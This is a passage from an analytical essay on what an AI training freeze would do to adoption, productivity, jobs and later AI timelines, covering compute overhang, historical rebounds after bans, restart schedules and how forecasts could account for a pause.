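The extra code put pressure on reviewers, because pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers didn't have to undo changes more often afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure would miss many kinds of defect. The company let developers use AI without limit, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from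 $42 to $856 per developer. Most firms are less enthusiastic about AI, so He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own until a task is finished. The table shows the combined effect on developers who adopted all three.

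| Measure of output | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value of zero would mean the two are used in fixed proportions, and a value of one would justify Anthropic's use of logarithms. If 0.25 applied to the whole economy, Anthropic's original estimate would fall from 1.8% a year to about 1.1%. Software may not be typical, but other industries also need people to approve what AI produces.

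Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers published more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If users need time, usage could grow during a freeze without any better model.

Other studies of programmers vary widely in their results. *Who is using AI to code* (2026), published in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29% of the functions in US Python code and has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Experienced developers gained, but beginners showed no significant benefit. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers, possibly because its data include later models.

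Controlled experiments could settle some of this, but they have become hard to run. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI. When METR tried again, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than before, but considers its new data unreliable (METR, 2026). The refusals suggest that developers value the tools, but developers also valued them in 2025, when the tools were slowing them down.

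### Profits and jobs

The gains are harder to find in company accounts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This would be consistent with the J-curve, since firms pay for the redesign before they benefit from it, but also with AI being less useful than managers had hoped. Competition could also hide real gains, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers doesn't become more profitable.

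New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. If AI adoption follows such a curve at the pace of the latest eight months of Census figures, half of US firms will use AI in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. That roughly matches Anthropic's assumption of ten years. However, the Census counts a firm as an adopter even if it uses AI for a single purpose. Anthropic assumes that every firm uses AI for every task in its sample, which would take much longer.

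AI's effects on employment are clearest for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford researchers who study payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) that US firms that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff relative to other firms, mostly by hiring fewer people. Experienced workers seem protected so far, perhaps because they have knowledge of their firm that a model lacks.

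*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than a couple of per cent. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents became common. The loss of junior jobs in America could partly reflect higher interest rates or pandemic overhiring, which affected technology firms more than most. If AI is the main cause, a freeze wouldn't restore those jobs, because firms would keep the models that let them hire fewer beginners.

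### Wider use and newer models

Most of these figures mix the effect of wider use with the effect of better models. Suppose 20% of workers use AI and each saves 5% of their time, which saves 1% of all working time. A year later, 30% use it and each saves 10%, which saves 3%. With the first year's models, wider use alone would have raised the saving by only half a point, to 1.5%. A forecast that the saving would keep rising by two points a year through a freeze would therefore overstate the rise by a factor of four.

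He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by estimating how much output changed after the release of each of three new Claude models. They couldn't, because developers were also using AI more heavily in those months. As a check, they applied the same method to a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and estimated an effect as large as those for the real releases.

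Their monthly results have the same problem. Developers who adopted AI produced 1.51 times as much after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Someone who started using Claude Code in July 2025 reached the sixth month in January and the ninth in April. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the jump between the sixth and ninth months could be due to practice, the new model or both.

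Demirer and colleagues measure each generation of tools separately. Autocomplete alone increased commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase in commits to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The effects also rose at around the time of major model launches. If AI had stopped improving in 2022, wider use of autocomplete would have given developers about a third of the gain in releases they now get. Some of the later gain came from the software around the models, which companies could have kept improving, but the agents also needed models that could use tools reliably.

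Anthropic's 1.8% estimate best isolates the effect of wider use because it holds the models fixed, but it relies on assumptions about adoption rather than observed growth. He et al. estimate that developers gained 12% when they started using AI, which is a cautious figure for the immediate effect of adoption. However, those developers used models of different ages, so this estimate doesn't hold the models fixed.

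### How much work stalled AI could do

In May 2025, Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even if AI progress totally stalled, people should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed and said that current algorithms were sufficient "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". He suggested that developers could learn a lot from recordings of people's screens at work. Given what companies pay in salaries, he thought automating these tasks would be worth the money even if developers had to teach the model each one separately.

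This claim is about a halt in new algorithms, with developers still training models on new data. A ban on all training would prevent that training, but a ban on larger pretraining runs would allow it, as would a rule that only stopped models from exceeding the current best overall. People who say AI would transform the economy even if it stopped improving may therefore be assuming a good deal of further training.

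Dwarkesh Patel replied in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he thinks less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. His main reason is that models don't learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, but still employed people to rewrite transcripts because they noticed small mistakes and got better over time. He could improve a model's work only by writing longer instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

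About 100 million Americans work in managerial, professional, sales and office jobs, so Patel's estimate of less than 25% could still mean nearly 25 million jobs, more than three times the number of people now unemployed. He and the Anthropic researchers disagree about whether existing methods could replace most white-collar workers, but neither side thinks the effects of those methods would be small.

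In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that mass automation of white-collar work was unlikely without further progress. But he thought a little fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's problem with transcripts. He also thought models usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, not because they couldn't learn on the job. If he is right, small training runs for individual customers could add a lot of value during a freeze, which gives companies another reason to want those runs exempted.

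Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, went further and dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for what models can't do. He argued that skilled immigrants start useful work almost immediately, so a model as capable as a person would spread even faster. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because firms already have contracts, laws and habits for employing people and can hold a person responsible for a mistake. But it does suggest a test. If companies could hire a model as easily as a person and still didn't, the problem would be its ability.

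Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give much more weight to diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into a product and spreading that product through society. He stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the work of getting law firms to adopt the tool. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that firms, laws and professional norms also have to change, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades.

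The models of 2026 make the simplest form of all three positions harder to hold. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests the company labelled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in just over a year. This seems to favour Bricken and Douglas, since programming has unusually good training data and automatic checks. But the programmers got new models several times during that period, so the rise doesn't show what AI can do once progress stalls. Most other white-collar work lacks such checks, and the leading models all fell short in Hong's tests on real office tasks.

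Patel's position has held up fairly well, although he underestimated what models could do without learning on the job. Fable 5.2's prototype operating system suggests that agents can keep enough in their notes to finish a long project. Patel still held in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that models couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if they could carry only written notes from one session to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution to this problem in 2026, and that Amodei had predicted the problem would prove easier than it seemed. In his August essay, Patel treats the solution as still to come.

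His argument from revenue has weakened. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies earned four orders of magnitude less than the tens of trillions of dollars paid to knowledge workers each year, because their models were nowhere near as capable. Bernstein's estimate of just under $300 billion for the industry's revenue would narrow the gap to about two orders of magnitude. The two figures may cover different companies, but growth must account for a large part of the change.

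Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the 78% of US firms that don't use AI and to the profits that haven't appeared. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also warns against revising one's view of AI's whole trajectory because of a single release. But programming has changed in a couple of years, and a researcher on an Epoch AI podcast described AI's diffusion as "extraordinarily fast". Their timescale of decades may be right for hospitals and courts but is already wrong for software companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, says they also expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, which is roughly what has happened to code reviewers.

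The dispute is hard to resolve while models keep improving, because each new model changes both what AI can do and how easily firms can use it. A long freeze would separate these effects by holding the models fixed. If Patel is right, adoption would level off once firms had automated the tasks today's models can handle, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms would keep finding new uses for the same models for many years.

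### Whether a freeze would speed up adoption

A freeze would give firms one less reason to delay adopting AI. Suppose an insurer can rebuild its claims department around a current model for $1.2 million and then save $100,000 a month, breaking even after a year. If it thinks a new model will make the rebuild obsolete by then, it expects no gain from rebuilding now and may as well wait. In a freeze that lasts three years, the same project would earn a profit of $2.4 million.

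Adoption would depend heavily on how long the freeze lasted and how certain firms were of its length. An insurer that expected a six-month pause might wait for the next model, especially if it thought AI companies would quickly make up the lost time. A pause that governments renewed every few months could be the worst case for adoption, because firms would never know how long a redesign would last. A fixed term of several years would give them a better reason to start redesigning.

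Waiting may not be the main obstacle, though. The company that He and colleagues studied changed its main coding tool and went through three model releases while its use of AI rose sharply, because individual developers could switch tools easily. Firms probably wait more before large projects that need new databases, contracts and jobs. A freeze would help with those projects, but it wouldn't make it easier to share medical records or decide who is liable when a model gets a diagnosis wrong.

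A fall in investment could instead slow adoption. A stock market crash would make it harder for start-ups that build products on AI models to raise money, and firms in a recession often postpone reorganisations that take years to produce benefits. But customers pay for much of the adoption work themselves, and they would still have the models. AI companies would also have more chips and engineers free to serve them. Internet use kept growing through the telecom crash.

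On the S-curve, half of US firms would use AI in 3.4 years at the recent pace. If firms stopped waiting for better models and adoption sped up by a quarter, that would fall to 2.7 years. If a recession halved the pace, it would rise to 6.7 years, so a severe recession could easily outweigh the gain from ending the wait. Without one, a long and predictable freeze would probably speed up adoption a little, mostly in large firms with complicated systems. Total output would still be lower than if AI had kept improving, because firms would be adopting weaker models.

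## What happens to timelines when a freeze ends

A two-year freeze may delay later AI models by less than two years. Companies may come out of the freeze with more chips, more money and better ideas than they had before it, all of which they can use for their next model. The net delay is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the freeze. It can range from almost nothing to the full two years, depending on what the freeze stops besides training.

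### What builds up during a freeze

Chips and ideas that pile up unused are called an overhang. Other things can pile up too, and stopping each would take a different kind of rule.

| What builds up | Use after the freeze | What would stop the build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A much larger first training run | A halt in chip production |
| Power and buildings | Somewhere to install the chips | A ban on new data centres or grid connections |
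| Data | Material for the first run | A ban on using existing models, or on keeping their output for training |
| Ideas | Better methods, ready to try | A ban on experiments and other capability research |
| Money | More chips and staff | A market crash, or doubt that the freeze will ever end |
| Research plans written by AI | Experiments that can start on the first day | A ban on using AI for AI research |

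A ban on only large training runs would not stop research, chip production or construction. A ban on all training would also stop most experiments, but chip factories and builders could carry on. During a blockade of Taiwan, researchers could keep working, but the supply of chips would dry up.

The research plans are probably worth the least. In two years, today's models could write thousands of proposals for experiments, complete with code, but nobody would have tested them. If one in fifty worked, a company would still have to run about fifty to find one that did, so the plans would save staff time more than chip time.

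### How far behind a two-year freeze would leave AI

As an illustration, suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year. Frontier laboratories may keep up that pace for another year or two, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If methods also improve 3.5-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 a year.

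Now suppose a freeze stops all training and all research on methods for two years, while chips keep accumulating at the usual rate. When it ends, companies have 25 times as many chips for training as when it began, just as they would have had anyway. They lack two years of better methods, which would have been worth a factor of 3.5² = 12.25. At the normal pace, making up that factor takes

ln 12.25 / ln 17.5 ≈ 0.9 years.

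When the freeze ends, the public still has to wait for a new model to be trained. If training takes four months, the best public model stays the same for two years and four months, and the first new release then cuts the gap to 0.9 years.

The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of freeze, leaving out the training time. The last column uses the earlier research equation with b = 1 to estimate the lag a year after work resumes.

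| What stops for two years | Lag when the freeze ends | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | None | None |
| All training and research; chips keep accumulating | 0.9 years | 0.1 years |
| Large training runs and new chips; research continues on installed chips | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Training, research and new chips | 2 years | 2 years |

Missed research is quick to make up in this model because the ideas are still there to be found, and researchers return with 25 times as many chips to test them on. Even with b = 0.5, which makes the catch-up slower, the lag falls to about 0.3 years after a year. Missed chips are different. Factories resume from where they stopped, so compute stays two years behind, and research gradually falls behind with it because it depends on compute. (If research could somehow keep its full pace on a fixed supply of chips, the lag at the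 end of the third kind of freeze would be 1.1 years.)

This calculation is simplified. Laboratories have achieved fivefold growth partly by giving training a larger share of their chips, which can't continue indefinitely. If training compute grew only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, at the latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, the 0.9 years would become 1.1, or 1.2 at the 2.25-fold growth projected in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Growth may also slow as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's projection assumes that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock adds a year to the time needed to build the next expansion.

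A laboratory that doubled its chips by renting from others would cut its lag by about three months. Experience is harder to acquire than chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that laboratories learn from each run how to do the next one. A team that goes straight to a run 25 times the size of its last one has skipped the smaller runs, where its mistakes would have cost less. Laboratories would therefore probably catch up in several steps over a year or so.

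A model of a later stage of AI development gives a similar result. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up research. If a pause of d months starts in month z, a milestone that would have come in month t comes in month t′ instead, where

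2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1).

By this formula, a one-year pause at the start delays the next milestone by the full year but the last milestone by only about five months, because the laboratory resumes with four times the compute and passes the later milestones faster than it would have without the pause.

### Whether other technologies rebounded

Opponents of a pause see this rebound as a reason not to pause. In the first example, a company could use 25 times as much training compute in a single step. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, that is worth about 21 ECI points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between. If most of the danger comes from sudden jumps, a two-year pause followed by a jump could be worse than steady progress.

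In 2023, a researcher for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, went through several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The graphs came from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He looked for precedents in which a clear trend paused because of an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth followed, driven by better inputs. He found no convincing example.

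The land speed record is the closest precedent for rapid catch-up after a freeze. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Fibre-optic cables also show a pause followed by a catch-up, but that pause had a technical cause, because the next generation needed three improvements at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that banned producers came back with much cheaper drink.

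AI Impacts suggests three reasons why rebounds are rare. First, temporary bans tend to last and often leave stricter rules behind. Scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and replaced the halt with guidelines a year later, but the rules are still stricter than before it. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Third, it reduces demand for the input that is supposed to keep improving. Demand from carmakers didn't affect jet engines, but AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips they use. AI Impacts therefore thinks AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

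The study is good evidence that governments rarely impose a complete ban and then lift it completely, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they do, because few of its hundreds of graphs can have included a pause with an outside cause. In the clearest such case, progress sped up afterwards.

A comment on AI Impacts' site also argues that AI is a special case, because research on the technology itself limits most technologies, while compute may limit AI and will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of the study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, another reader proposed the interwar naval treaties as an example. They limited warships but not progress in aircraft, and US aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The study's author replied that the available naval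 figures are in places wrong by a factor of ten, and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. He seems right about this case, since the United States was at war and would have built many ships anyway.

The critics have the better argument if the freeze is short. If customers kept paying for existing models, chipmakers would still have a large market and most researchers would stay. Orders might dip for some months, as the earlier estimates suggest, but most of two years' worth of chips would still accumulate. AI Impacts' reasons carry more weight for a ten-year freeze, because by then students would have chosen other careers and factories would have switched to other products.

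A freeze could still be worthwhile even if progress rebounded strongly afterward. The reader who proposed the naval treaties noted that an overhang doesn't mean a full catch-up. In every row of the table, AI is at or below its old trend, so society reaches each level no earlier than it would have without a freeze. The drawback is that society has less time at each level once progress resumes.

### Ways to soften the restart

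The simplest remedy is to lift the limit gradually. Suppose, after the two-year freeze, a government lets the largest permitted run grow tenfold a year while the supply of chips grows fivefold. The permitted runs would take 4.6 years to catch up with the available chips, and companies would release several models on the way. A faster schedule would use up the backlog sooner but with bigger jumps between models.

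A planned schedule helps only if the government can carry it out. *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways a ceiling could end suddenly, for instance if a court finds it illegal or a rival country's breakthrough frightens the public. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone who proposes a ceiling to decide in advance what will follow it.

Gan describes a restart that holds progress to its old speed. In his model, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that used half its compute for capability research before a one-year pause needs only an eighth afterwards to resume at its old speed. It could use the compute this frees for safety research or for customers. A regulator could require this by capping the share of compute used for capability research, but a laboratory racing a rival wouldn't do it voluntarily.

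Governments could also prevent the backlog by limiting chip production along with training, which is the only way to make a two-year freeze delay AI progress by close to two years. The main argument for this comes from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of Plan A, the US-China deal in *AI 2040*. It notes that the deal holds back software from about 2030 but lets total compute grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Unused ideas would also accumulate, because companies would publish their research and an international body would rule some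 methods too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all of those methods at once.

The AI Futures Project proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. One of the four principles of its Plan A is that progress should be reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the chips there would stop working without regular encrypted messages from Beijing. China would build in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

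Forethought doubts that this would work. The wronged country might need days to detect a breach, and by then the cheater could have finished its new models or copied them elsewhere. The wronged country might also decide not to act, for fear that if it destroyed the cheater's data centres, the cheater would destroy its data centres in return. The same fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but under Plan A it would discourage enforcement. The wronged country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By 2040 these could make up much of the physical economy. This last doubt is the most serious, because better technology can't remove it.

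Forethought would rather hold chips roughly constant and let software advance slowly, but this has drawbacks. Better methods leak more easily than data centres, and progress through larger models may be safer if it lets researchers keep using designs whose reasoning they can read. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would also matter far more in a world with few legal ones. Forethought still leans towards limiting chips first, mainly because governments could add more later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that people already relied on. The importance of this choice depends on how likely disaster is without a deal. Someone who thinks disaster is 99% likely anyway would see little added danger in a faster explosion. But if someone puts the risk at 10%, partly because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, Plan A's chips could make things much worse.

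### Forecasts that allow for a stop

Forecasters often don't say whether their dates allow for a freeze. The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. So when Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 in the group's first update of 2026, he was changing his view of the technology, not of politics. Prediction sites such as Metaculus usually ask only for the date, so each forecaster has to account for the chance of a war or a treaty in that date. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts told AI researchers to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but it is unclear whether a legal pause would count as one.

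Few forecasters estimate the probability of a pause. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A, or something like it, has a 5% to 20% chance of happening in its authors' view. Forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan rarely include an estimate of its effect on AI.

An invented example shows how the chance of a treaty changes a median date. Suppose that without any interruption, a milestone has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2030, 60% by the end of 2031 and 68% by the end of 2032. Suppose also that there is a probability p of a treaty that delays it by ten years, as Plan A does with superintelligence. For the next few years, the milestone can arrive only if there is no treaty, so the new median is the date by which the uninterrupted forecast reaches 0.5/(1 − p). If p is 20%, that threshold is 62.5%, which the forecast reaches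 during 2032.

| Chance of an interruption | Net delay if it happens | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | End of 2030 |
| 5% | Ten years | Spring 2031 |
| 20% | Ten years | Spring 2032 |
| 20% | 0.9 years | Spring 2031 |

The example assumes that any interruption comes before the milestone. If the milestone might come first, the median moves less.

Plan A thus implies adding between three and 16 months to this median, although a treaty would delay the milestone by ten years. A median describes the future poorly whether or not there is a treaty. A forecaster who says 2032 might expect slow technical progress and no interference, or fast progress and a real chance of a treaty, and these call for quite different preparations. Forecasts would be more useful if they gave one date for uninterrupted progress, along with a probability and a net delay for each kind of interruption.

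### Early or late, short or long

The rebound adds to the AI Futures Project's case for slowing down late rather than early. By Gan's formula, a one-year pause delays the last milestone by about nine months if it starts in month 12 of the 18, compared with five months if it starts at the beginning.

But Gan's estimates of risk mostly favour an early pause. He starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If companies pause for a year at the start, move their research compute to safety and then advance at the old pace, the risk falls to 15%. An early pause reduces risk the most in this version because safety lessons keep their full value and protect every later model. A late pause helps less because the current model is already dangerous to have around and there is little development left for those lessons to make safer. After about month 16, a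 pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk.

The best time to pause changes if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn early stops applying. It is then best to start the pause after about nine months, which cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. These figures rest on judgments nobody can check, but in this model, pausing a few months too early raises the risk only slightly, while pausing much too late can do harm. Gan's model assumes that the danger ends with the last milestone. If it continues, late safety research is worth more because there is more danger left to protect against.

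When to stop also depends on who stops. In Gan's model of rival countries, rules that slow only the leader late in the period can lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because the follower catches up just when both have very capable models. A country acting alone therefore has more reason to slow down early or spread out the delay, while a late stop makes more sense as part of an agreement.

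In a freeze of a few weeks, companies mostly lose the time they need to stop and restart. A freeze of six months to two years could give researchers time to study the best existing models without driving many people out of the field, but if only training stops, AI progress will probably return close to its old trend. Governments that want to delay later milestones by years would have to limit chips from the start, because every month of chip production makes the restart faster. For a very long freeze, they would also need a plan for restarting that could survive several changes of government.
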